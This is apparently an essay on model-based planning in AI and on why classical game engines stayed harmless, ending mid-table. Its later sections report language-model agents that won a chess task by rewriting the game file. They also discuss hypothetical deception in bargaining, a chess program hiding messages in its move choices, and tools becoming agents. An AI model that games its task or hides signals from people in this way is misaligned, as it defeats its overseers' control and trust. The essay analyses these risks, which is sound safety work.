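In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues switched parts of MuZero's search on and off across eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. They trained each version ten times per task and scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full algorithm gets 100%.

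| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and in play after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it produced better targets and more useful experience. Searching during play mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-part pendulum, but little in most other tasks. Giving trained agents 625 search passes per move, many more than they had trained with, lowered their scores by a median of 4.7 points. That test did not include Go, where more passes do help.

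Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the exact simulator. The median score rose by only about two points, so the model's errors weren't the main limit on these tasks. They also tried breadth-first search, which tries all the actions in order instead of following the policy network, and scores collapsed even with the exact simulator. The value network had learned from sensible play, so it probably overrated positions that follow from moves MuZero would never make.

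Even with exact rules, a planner can exploit errors in its evaluation, a problem closely related to model exploitation. Chess engines have this problem too, but the evaluation is the only part that can be wrong, and their programmers can check it for any position by searching deeper from there.

The breadth-first result also suggests that the policy network keeps MuZero's search away from positions it would misjudge. He et al. found more direct evidence by replacing the value network with random play inside the model, so that the search depended on the model's predictions. Without guidance from the policy network, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. With guidance, it played better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than with a search that used the simulator. They also confirmed that, in Cart Pole, the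 model made smaller errors on the paths the policy network favoured.

A plan can fail because the model is wrong or because the planner missed a better plan. Jia and colleagues took failures on problems with a known solution and checked whether the model rated that solution above the candidates the planner had tried. In PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, it did so in 17 of 20 failures, so in those cases the planner had not found a good plan. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the model never rated the known solution higher. The rule for scoring Metaworld outcomes separated successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.94 (0.5 is chance) on images of what really happened, but only 0.54 on the model's predicted outcomes.

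A wider search helps with the first kind of failure. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that one large search solved 67.4% of PushT problems, while a small search with replanning solved 36.1% using the same imperfect score. *IMWM* (2026) gave a planner the true dynamics and found that it still failed often because its search was too limited. In Metaworld, however, the predictions were the problem, and Jia and colleagues did better without the model. For each task, they averaged the 30 best-matching recorded action sequences and executed the result. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, compared with at most 87 when using the model to choose among recorded sequences.

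### Staying close to the data

A planner can also keep its model but consider only actions like those in the training data. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot arm. A person steered the arm for about four hours, pushing objects around with no particular goal. The researchers used the recordings to train a model that predicts camera images and a *sampler* that proposes short movements like the recorded ones. MCTS builds its tree only from the sampler's proposals, and a second controller carries out the plan, correcting it from new camera images.

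The sampler does explicitly what MuZero's policy network does as a side effect. Khorrambakht and colleagues say the sampler reduces *hallucinations*, meaning predicted images of things that couldn't happen. The reasoning is sound, but they report no comparison with a planner that lacks the sampler, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Khorrambakht and colleagues' main results also come from inside the learned model. On 100 starting positions of a PushT task, the planner brought the block within 5 centimetres of its target, at roughly the right angle, in 92% of cases. The better of two programs that imitate human demonstrations did so in 70%. But the planner chose plans that the model predicted would succeed, and success was then measured in the same model, so a plan that works only in the model would still count as a success. The real arm carried out some of the plans, but the paper illustrates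 these runs without giving a success rate.

### Does pessimism work?

*Pessimistic planning* allows unfamiliar actions but marks them down. The usual method trains an *ensemble*, several models that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Where the data are plentiful, the models tend to agree, and where they are thin, the predictions differ. MOPO, a standard algorithm that the survey *World Models* (2026) describes, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

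$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here u measures the disagreement within the ensemble and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the best-looking of 100 unfamiliar actions had an average estimate of 0.75. If u is 0.1 for these actions and 0 for the familiar one, λ = 2 lowers the 0.75 to 0.55 and leaves the familiar action's 0.6 unchanged. The planner then usually makes the right choice. But if an unfamiliar action were actually worth 0.75, the same penalty would make the planner reject it.

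*WOMBET* (2026) proves that a planner with such a penalty maximises a lower bound on the true reward. The guarantee holds only if u is at least as large as the harm the model's errors can do. Disagreement between models doesn't ensure this, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. On Wall, a penalty on disagreement among five models raised success from 39% to 61%, compared with 82% with corrected data. All five had probably learned from the same wrong positions.

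Tian and colleagues got further, to 76%, with a check that doesn't use an ensemble. A small network estimates how far the agent must have moved between two successive predicted states. If the planned actions don't add up to that movement, the plan is penalized. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It didn't significantly help planners that seldom exploited their model, and their success rates fell on some tasks.

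Pessimism also has a drawback when the data are poor. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, give the example of two slot machines. All the recorded data come from the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps playing the first machine forever. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, treats each model in the ensemble as a possible version of the environment, so it learns to try the second machine briefly and keep playing whichever is better.

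Across 33 standard datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. It still measures disagreement, but only to decide where to stop an imagined rollout. Rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. Model errors compound over that length, but discounting also shrinks the influence of the value estimate at the end, which can be badly inflated. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and only 0.13 after 200. Long rollouts therefore trade errors in the value network for errors in the model, which helps when the model is accurate.

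Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found that pessimism made a robot less safe in a simulated navigation task with moving obstacles and a limited view. Penalising disagreement within an ensemble of learned models raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, even though pessimism ought to be most useful when an experiment can end in a crash. The penalty steered the robot towards places where its model made confident predictions, but these weren't the safe places, because disagreement was almost unrelated to how close the robot was to a collision. Wang expects such penalties to work better where the robot can observe everything and its movements are smooth.

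Penalising the danger directly worked far better with the same model and planner. A penalty on paths that came close to an obstacle cut collisions to 1%, which is unsurprising because distance to an obstacle nearly defines a collision. A penalty from a small network trained on past episodes to predict collisions cut them to 14%. The network approach applies to more kinds of danger, but it needs records of real collisions, so it is practical only where some crashes are acceptable.

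## How close do these systems come to planning in the open world?

*Open-world planning* means planning with a model that covers the physical and social world in which the system runs, with no fixed list of objects or actions. Researchers have mostly removed the obstacles to it one or two at a time. The table shows which assumptions each planner drops and keeps. Unlimited simulation has two columns because a program may need exact rules to choose a move, abundant practice to learn, or both.

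| System | Deterministic outcomes | Short list of actions | Perfect information | Exact rules during search | Abundant practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Keeps |
| Stochastic MuZero | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Keeps |
| Sampled MuZero | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Keeps |
| EfficientZero | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops |
| Student of Games | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
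| Ataraxos | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps |
| LAMIR | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops | Keeps |

Ataraxos's entry for deterministic outcomes rests on card games such as Hanabi, since Stratego has no dice or shuffled deck.

No published search algorithm appears to drop all of these assumptions at once. EfficientZero V2 samples continuous actions, learns its own model and needs little training data, but it has no chance nodes and no way to account for an opponent's hidden information. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) applies a version of MuZero to Skyjo, a card game with a shuffled deck, face-down cards and up to eight players. Its network also predicts who will win and how the players will rank, which encourages its hidden state to retain information about unseen cards. At its best, SkyNet won 75.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary MuZero.

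Skyjo has both chance and hidden information, but SkyNet's search represents neither. Its dynamics function returns one state per action, and the search keeps no probability distribution over the face-down cards. It also chooses from only 16 actions. Haile tested it against MuZero and simple hand-written opponents, so nobody knows how it would perform against a program with chance nodes or belief states.

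### Why the parts don't simply add up

The obvious next step would be to combine chance nodes, sampled actions and belief states in one search, but each of them multiplies the size of the tree. If a planner considers 20 sampled actions at every step, and each action has 32 possible chance outcomes, there are 640 possibilities after one step, 409,600 after two and about 262 million after three. If each of two players could also hold any of ten hands, there would be 100 versions of every possibility.

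MCTS handles large trees by ignoring most branches. A search for an equilibrium can't ignore them as freely, because an action missing from the tree may be the one an opponent would use to exploit the strategy. The sampled actions also have to suit every hand the player might hold. A bet that makes sense with two Aces may never come up in a sample drawn for a weak hand, yet the search has to compute how often the player would make that bet with each hand.

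LAMIR also trains on games that record what both players privately knew, but a robot or a negotiating program doesn't find out what the people around it were thinking, even afterwards. Kubíček and Lisý left chance out of LAMIR to study hidden information separately.

Components that work well alone can also interfere with each other. In *UniZero*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2024) added a consistency loss like EfficientZero's to MuZero and trained the program on *Pong*. It learned quickly when it saw the last four frames. When it saw only the latest frame, which doesn't show which way the ball is moving, it failed to learn within 500,000 steps. Pu and colleagues explain that the loss pulls each predicted state towards the encoding of a single frame, which removes information the program needs about earlier frames.

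### One network for many tasks

Pu and colleagues designed UniZero to fix this memory problem. It replaces MuZero's dynamics function with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer stores recent hidden states and actions separately and uses them for every prediction, so no single hidden state has to summarise the past. MCTS then runs on these predictions as usual. In the VisualMatch test, the program is shown a colour and must pick it out again after a period of distraction. UniZero's success rate stayed high as this period grew longer, while MuZero did badly at every length.

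The same design lets one network learn several games. On eight Atari games, a single UniZero network averaged 46% on the human-normalised scale, compared with 32% for eight separate UniZero networks and 22% for a single MuZero network. Training on the games together seems to have improved performance. The gain disappeared on the more varied set of all 26 Atari 100k games, where *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 31% for the shared network and 38% for separate ones.

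That later paper traces the problem to a loss of *plasticity*, the network's ability to keep learning. When the network was trained on eight games, it learned *Pong* smoothly, but its score in *Seaquest*, a submarine game, rose and then collapsed. At the same time, many of the network's units stopped responding to any input, and the values in its hidden states grew out of control. The researchers think that the easy games dominated the training signal and that different games pulled the shared weights in opposite directions.

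ScaleZero, the revised system from Pu and colleagues, uses a *mixture of experts*. Several small networks replace one large layer, and a router sends each input to only a few of them, so that different games can use different weights. The team also tried other remedies, including giving the network an input that identified the game, but none helped as consistently.

| Benchmark | Separate UniZero networks | One ScaleZero network |
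|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games, mean human-normalised score | 38% | 39% |
| 18 DeepMind Control tasks, mean score out of 1,000 | 787 | 770 |
| *Zork1*, a text adventure, points | 44 | 44 |
| *Detective*, a text adventure, points | 295 | 280 |

One network can therefore cover many tasks with little loss in performance. The level of play is still low compared with the original EfficientZero, which averaged 194% on the same 26 Atari games with a separate network for each. ScaleZero also has separate output layers for different tasks, and separate input networks for the control tasks. It has to train on every task it covers, and the experiments don't test whether it can handle a task it wasn't trained on.

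### Learning Minecraft inside a model

Minecraft is closer to an open world than Atari is. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated 3D landscape, and a player who wants a diamond must first gather materials and craft a series of tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3 (also written DreamerV3), the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a specially designed sequence of lessons. All the agents in the experiment collected a diamond within 100 million steps of play.

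Dreamer 4 learned to do it without playing the game, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The researchers first trained a transformer to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then added outputs that imitate the players and predict rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, they trained the policy in futures generated by the model, with a penalty for straying far from the imitated behaviour.

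Dreamer 4 avoids much of the multiplication described above because it doesn't build a search tree. In training, it follows one imagined future from each starting point, and during play its policy picks an action without comparing alternatives. This lets it handle about a billion possible actions at each step, since any combination of 23 keys can be paired with one of 121 mouse movements. It also lets it cope with a model that can generate different futures from the same starting point, and with receiving only a first-person view. Dreamer 4 also has no opponent whose private knowledge it must reason about.

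Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer 4 for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but found a diamond in only 0.7%. A vision-language model that they trained to imitate the same players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 also did better than its own imitation policy after practice inside its world model, most of all for the hardest items. But the researchers supplied the long-range plan through a fixed sequence of prompts that specified which item to pursue next.

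The model itself was much better than earlier ones. A person playing inside it with the real game's controls completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed five in the best earlier model, partly because after a few blocks were placed, that model added large structures nobody had built.

### Robots that plan in larger steps

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner that works on real robot arms. Its network first learned from ordinary video to predict the hidden states of missing parts of a scene, rather than their pixels. It then learned the effects of actions from 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. A person sets the goal by showing the robot a picture of the desired result. The planner evaluates 800 possible movements, refines them over ten rounds, and picks one whose predicted hidden state is close to that of the picture. The robot makes that movement,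 looks again and replans.

The robots were in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. The planner picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a program that imitates human demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. The researchers ran only ten trials per task in each laboratory, but these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Each action took 16 seconds to compute, even though the planner looked only one action ahead.

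The planner could succeed while looking so little ahead because people had divided the task into stages and given it a picture of each: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final result. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) repeated the task with only the final picture, and the same kind of planner failed every trial. To fetch a cup, a gripper must often first move away from its own final position. That makes the scene look less like the goal, so a planner that always reduces the difference won't make that first move.

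One remedy is to let the search take several actions as a single step. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds this to MuZero. For each state, its network predicts the longest run of actions that the policy would follow in full with a probability above one half. If each action has a probability of 0.8, the run stops at three actions, because three in a row have a probability of 0.8³, or 0.51, and four have 0.41. The dynamics function then jumps directly to the state at the end of the run, so the search can reach further ahead with the same number of passes.

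With runs of up to three actions, OptionZero averaged 1,054% of the human score on 26 Atari games, compared with 923% for MuZero. The 131.58% improvement reported in the abstract is a difference in percentage points, and the relative gain is about 14%. Allowing runs of up to six actions gave 1,026%, so longer runs brought no further benefit. The runs are also limited to combinations of the original actions.

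The hierarchical robot planner uses two learned models. One predicts the effect of individual arm movements. The other predicts further ahead, treating a chunk of movements, compressed into four numbers, as a single step. The planner first searches for a sequence of these longer steps that leads to the goal picture. It then takes the state predicted after the first step as a subgoal and searches for individual movements that reach it. Both searches use the same kind of hidden state, so no person has to supply pictures of the intermediate stages.

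Given a single goal image, this method placed the cup correctly in 70% of 50 trials and the box in 60% of another 50. It also helped in simulation, and in PushT, the block-pushing task, its advantage grew with the distance to the goal.

| Steps between start and goal | One-level planner | Two-level planner |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

The two-level planner comes closer to open-world planning than any game-playing system, because it acts in rooms it hasn't seen and works out its own intermediate steps. But for the robot arm, its long-range model was trained on stretches of at most four seconds, so "long-range" still means a very short time.

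### Agents built on language models

Language-model agents have gone much further with open-ended tasks. As of late 2026, they carry out long software and research projects, mostly without an explicit search tree. Such an agent receives a task in words, writes out its reasoning, and takes an action such as editing a file or running a command. It then reads the result and continues. It has no separate dynamics function, visit counts or value for each option.

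Such an agent can still be a planner in the sense used so far. If it writes that changing one function will break two others, and that adding a new function would be safer, it has compared the predicted consequences of two actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, points out that Dreamer 4 and language models are trained similarly. Both learn to predict a large and varied body of recorded data, then improve a policy on sequences that the model generates. In a language model, though, one network is both the policy and the model of the world.

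This arrangement avoids several difficulties of tree search. The network proposes a few actions as text, so nobody has to list every possible action. A prediction in words can skip from "rewrite the parser" to "run the tests" without predicting every keystroke in between. General knowledge learned from text also replaces millions of practice games.

Software also suits these agents because programming tools let them try a change, run the tests and undo the change if the tests fail, much as a simulator lets AlphaZero try out moves. An agent can therefore do well even when its own predictions are unreliable. It can't work this way when an action is irreversible, such as sending a message to a customer or making an incision during surgery.

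Researchers have also tried to improve the predictions themselves. One method trains a language model to write down a plan's expected outcome and estimated chance of success before committing to the plan. It works better when the model first trains on predicting what really happens, then learns the format, and then practises with rewards for accurate, useful forecasts. A model that is only shown examples learns to produce text that looks like a forecast without getting better at forecasting. The tests so far cover information searches and mathematical reasoning, where mistakes do little harm.

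### Must a general agent contain a model of the world?

Language-model agents can do a lot without an explicit world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, a general agent contains a world model even if it was built without an explicit one.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent sees the whole state. The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the fridge", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success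 must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′. The error of the estimate is at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time. A robot can press a left button to bet that the door will open on at most k of the next 50 pushes, or a right button to bet that it will open on more than k. A competent robot presses right when k is 20 and left when k is 45. It switches at about k = 35, and dividing 35 by 50 gives the probability of 0.7.

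Each push counts as two subgoals and the button as one, so this goal has a depth of 101. The formula then gives a maximum error of 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. With deeper goals, even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If one push in a thousand jams the door until the robot frees it, the same depth allows an error of 0.0045 in the estimated probability of a jam, more than four times the true value.

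Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents that didn't meet the conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that they see only in part. Randomised agents must have δ below one half, and the estimates from them are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original result requires.

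Richens and colleagues conclude that no route to general agents avoids learning a model. This holds if "general" means reliably achieving long sequences of goals. An agent whose goals extend only to the next step needs no model, and they prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The theorem shows only that a general agent's behaviour contains this information, not that the agent looks ahead or that its network has a separate part that makes predictions.

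Applying the theorem to language-model agents takes some caution, because their competence is uneven and the world they work in keeps changing. Still, it is reasonable to expect that an agent which reliably completes long tasks in a domain has learned a good deal about how that domain works. The theorem also implies that no agent, whatever its design, can be reliably good at long tasks where the dynamics are too complicated to learn, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to build a general agent.

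### What is still missing

**Long horizons** remain hard for planners that work from images. Dreamer 4's model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds of play, but finding a diamond takes about 24,000 actions over 20 minutes. Items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason as the model runs. Errors also accumulate over longer plans, as they do in MuZero. Language-model agents can work for much longer because they keep written notes, but a note such as "the cup is on the shelf" is too imprecise to guide a gripper.

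**New objects and actions** are a partly solved problem. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but gave it the players' actions for only one, the ordinary Overworld. In the other two, which look very different, it achieved 76% to 80% of the accuracy it would have had with a full set of action records. A model trained without video of the Nether, one of those two dimensions, predicted it badly. A model can therefore apply what it has learned about the controls to a place for which it has no action records, but only if it has seen video of that place.

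The robot planners also have a fixed set of controls. Every action in *V-JEPA 2* consists of seven numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before one worked. A language-model agent can write a program and then use it as a new tool, so its set of actions is open-ended, unlike that of any tree search covered here.

**Goals without a score** need a substitute that the planner can measure. The robot arms need a picture of the finished task, which is impractical for a goal such as "keep the kitchen tidy". Dreamer 4 learned its rewards from event labels in the recordings, and a game can generate such labels automatically. Even small changes to a score can go wrong. When Haile added a penalty for each step to discourage very long games of Skyjo, both programs often learned to end the game as fast as possible instead of trying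 to win it. Language-model agents accept goals in ordinary words but must then judge what the words require.

The largest gap is in planning that involves other people. The robot and Minecraft planners don't model anyone else's intentions. Student of Games, Ataraxos and LAMIR account for what an opponent knows, but they work in games where the rules fix what each player wants and what each could be hiding. A planner negotiating rent would have to guess the lowest amount the landlord would accept, and might never learn whether it had guessed right. The landlord could also adapt to the planner's tactics, as a poker opponent can. A language model can draw on a vast amount of writing about how people behave, but it lacks the kind of guarantee available in poker that a clever opponent can't exploit it.

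## Which assumptions kept classical game engines harmless?

Chess engines have played better than any human for about twenty years, and their main harm has been cheating at tournaments. No engine has acted against the people running it or done anything outside the game. If one of the four technical assumptions explains this record, any algorithm that drops that assumption deserves extra caution. If something else explains it, a planner could drop all four and still be as safe as a chess engine.

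### Is a chess engine a tool or an agent?

Chess engines are often said to be harmless because they are only tools. The best-known version of this idea is in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) by Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents.

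In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Karnofsky argued that such a program has no reason to trick anyone, since its instructions don't include making sure the driver takes the route. His other examples of tools include Rybka, a leading chess engine of the time.

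Chess is the hard case for the distinction between tools and agents. An engine searches for ways to reach a goal while an opponent tries to stop it, and it finds a new plan whenever the old one fails, which is much of what people fear in an agent. In analysis mode, the engine lists the best moves with their scores, and in playing mode it uses the same search but makes the move itself. By Karnofsky's definition, switching Rybka from analysis to playing mode therefore turns it from a tool into an agent, but it becomes no more dangerous. AlphaZero also played its millions of training games without anyone approving its moves.

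Calling a chess engine a tool explains little about why it is safe, because whether it counts as one depends on the definition. *Superintelligence 16*, a reading group's notes and discussion on the part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that covers tools, quotes his definition of a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". A chess engine doesn't meet this definition, because its designers built it to pursue checkmate. One participant preferred to call something a tool if it waits for a request and otherwise does nothing, a definition that a chess engine easily meets.

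### The argument over tool AI

Karnofsky's larger claim was that a very capable future AI could run as a tool, and that it would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. People could look at its reasoning before acting on it and use it to test any goal they planned to give an agent. He expected most AI to develop this way because programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, though he wasn't highly confident this would hold for all intelligent systems. Critics had told him that even scoring the options might require gathering data, which is itself an action. He answered that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more.

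In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, pointed out that nobody had explained how to build four parts of the proposal. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan.

Chess makes all four easy or unnecessary. The rules define what the user wants and determine the consequences of every move, and decades of research have produced good ways to search. A player doesn't need an explanation, because they can try the move and see what happens. Yudkowsky used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to show how hard explanation could be in other domains. If a player asks why Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

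A designer could require the plans to be understandable, but the program would still need a precise measure of good advice. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate.

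Part of this problem has a fairly clean solution, which Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, sets out. An adviser can be optimised for the results its advice produces, or for the results that would follow *if* the client took the advice. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and the client would accept it 30% of the time, while plan B is worth 6 and the client would accept it 90% of the time. The expected results are

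$$0.3 \times 10 = 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$$

An adviser scored on results recommends B, and could raise its score further by presenting B more persuasively. If the adviser is instead scored on how valuable the plan would be if followed, it recommends A and gains nothing from persuasion. A chess engine in analysis mode is the second kind of adviser. It lists the best move first, even if that move looks too strange for any human to play. Drexler cautions that a plan can still satisfy its stated objective in a perverse way, and that competition between developers may favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

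Yudkowsky also doubted that people would keep software in tool mode. A car's stability control acts without the driver's approval, and a trading program that places orders within microseconds can't wait for a human. Later developments support him. Language-model agents now work alone for long stretches because waiting for approval at every step would make them much less useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* still defends the view that AI is a tool people can and should control, but it presents this partly as a recommendation.

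Bostrom objects that a powerful search may return a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, and a person who follows it will cause harm even though the program only displayed it. A sophisticated search may also become agent-like before it displays anything, because it might plan how to run itself, including what data to collect and how to use the available computers. *Tools want to become agents* argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan a clever tool could propose is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

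Chess engines manage their own search in a modest way, spending more time on difficult positions and looking deeper into forcing lines. But the only resource they manage is their allotted time, and a plan in their search tree can only be a sequence of moves.

### Four assumptions, four counterexamples

One harmless planner that lacks a given assumption, whether determinism, a short list of actions, perfect information or unlimited simulation, is enough to show that the assumption isn't necessary for safety. It doesn't show that dropping the assumption adds no risk, and dropping each of the four does create its own hazard.

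Backgammon programs cannot assume determinism, because the game uses dice. They have played at the level of the best humans since the 1990s and are as harmless as chess engines. A planner can therefore reason about chance safely, at least when the odds are known and a loss has no consequences outside the game.

The new hazard is that a program may gamble deliberately. Suppose an investment program maximises its average wealth and can repeatedly take a bet that doubles its wealth with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses all of it. Each bet raises the average by 2%, so the program always accepts. After 20 bets its average wealth is up by 49%, but the chance it has any money left is 0.51^20, or about one in 700,000. In backgammon, maximising the average is sensible because no single game can ruin the player. Going back to a deterministic model wouldn't make the investment program safer, because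 the market would still be random and the model could overrate gambles for the reasons Rezende and colleagues found.

Libratus, DeepStack and Student of Games play poker without perfect information, and all three bluff as part of good play, but none has misled anyone about anything except its cards. A program can therefore use deception skilfully in one setting without becoming deceptive in general. Bluffing is acceptable in poker, however, because the players know it is allowed and the rules fix what each of them can hide.

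Concealment becomes a hazard when a narrow program deals with people outside a game. A purchasing program that bargains with suppliers can gain by hiding its top price, just as a poker player can gain by hiding a weak hand. If it can write messages, it may also gain by inventing a rival offer. Like the bluffs in the King-or-Jack game, this lie could result from the calculation without anyone programming it.

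Oil refineries are the best evidence that having too many actions to list doesn't by itself make a planner try to get around its operators. Since the 1970s, they have used model predictive control, the same cycle of planning and replanning that TD-MPC2 follows. The controller chooses valve settings by predicting their effect on temperatures and pressures, and each valve can take any position in its range. Controllers can contribute to accidents, which is why refineries also have separate emergency shutdown systems, but no controller has searched for ways to get around its operators.

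The refinery shows that safety doesn't depend on being able to count the actions, but engineers can still list its valves and limit each one's range, so it doesn't show that open-ended actions are safe. Even here, the hazard is an *unlisted action*, a combination of settings that nobody has considered. A robot arm can keep every joint within its permitted angle and still swing into a person. A tester could examine every output of AlphaZero's chess network, but only a tiny sample of the actions open to a simulated human body. With a language-model agent that writes its own programs, engineers don't even have a complete list of controls to limit.

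EfficientZero learns from limited practice and is no more dangerous than MuZero, so learning quickly is not a threat in itself. But EfficientZero practised in an emulator, where failed trials do no damage, so it does not test whether learning is safe when failures have real consequences.

*Costly real trials* are hazardous because the program has to make some of its mistakes on real equipment or near real people, and because developers have fewer chances to discover rare failures. If a finished program completes 44 million trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 15 million trials. After 100 trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

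Each of these systems keeps most of the other protections, so dropping all four at once might still be dangerous. The refinery is some evidence against this. All four assumptions fail there, because the controller chooses from a continuous range, random disturbances affect the plant, sensors miss much of what happens inside it, and the engineers can run only a few experiments. The controller copes by measuring the results and correcting its plan, without representing chance or hidden information in its search. But the refinery has no opponent, so it is only weak evidence about a planner that combines all four abilities in dealing with people.

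### The closed domain as a rival explanation

Engines may instead have been safe because they worked in a closed domain. Their models contained only the game, they could output only moves, the rules defined the goal exactly, and every game ended. The same kind of test can show which of these conditions matters most.

The refinery controller lacks the last two conditions. Its goal is a formula that engineers wrote and sometimes revise, weighing the value of the products against energy and other costs. It also runs for months with nothing like the end of a game, although each plan covers only a limited time. It meets the other two conditions, since its model covers only the plant and its outputs are only equipment settings.

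In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language-model agents to win a game against a strong chess engine. As with classical engines, the rules defined victory and the game had an end. But the agents knew about computers as well as chess, and they could run commands on the machine that hosted the game. Some of them won by rewriting the file that stored the position. AlphaZero had the same goal and a much stronger search for chess moves, but it could neither represent this plan nor carry it out.

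These two cases suggest that classical game engines were harmless mainly because of what their models contained and the range of outputs they could produce. A remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, which Drexler recalls from a conversation around 1990, supports this. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but a system could pursue it by converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The rules of chess don't forbid this, but an engine doesn't do it because its model contains no resources to convert.

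Limiting a program's outputs gives less protection if its model is broad. Suppose a chess program can output only moves but has a detailed model of the person who reads them. Whenever two moves are equally good, its choice between them can carry one bit of information. Forty such choices can carry 40 bits, enough for five characters of text. A program that models only the board has no reason to use this channel, because its predictions don't depend on how the opponent interprets a move.

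Broad knowledge alone doesn't make a system dangerous either. Drexler gives the example of a machine translator, which needs to know something about chemistry, history, sport and human motives to translate well. Its developers train it on enormous collections of text, but only to turn one string of words into another, not to choose translations for their effect on the world. So a system can be harmless if it has broad knowledge but doesn't plan, like a translator, or if it plans but lacks broad knowledge, like a chess engine.

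Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes two properties of AI systems. A system has *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith's argument about catastrophic risk concerns systems with both properties and advanced abilities. AlphaZero has agentic planning within its game but no strategic awareness.

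Richard Ngo divides agency into finer components in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) and treats each as a matter of degree. A chess engine has most of these components.

| Component of agency | Meaning | Does a chess engine have it? |
|---|---|---|
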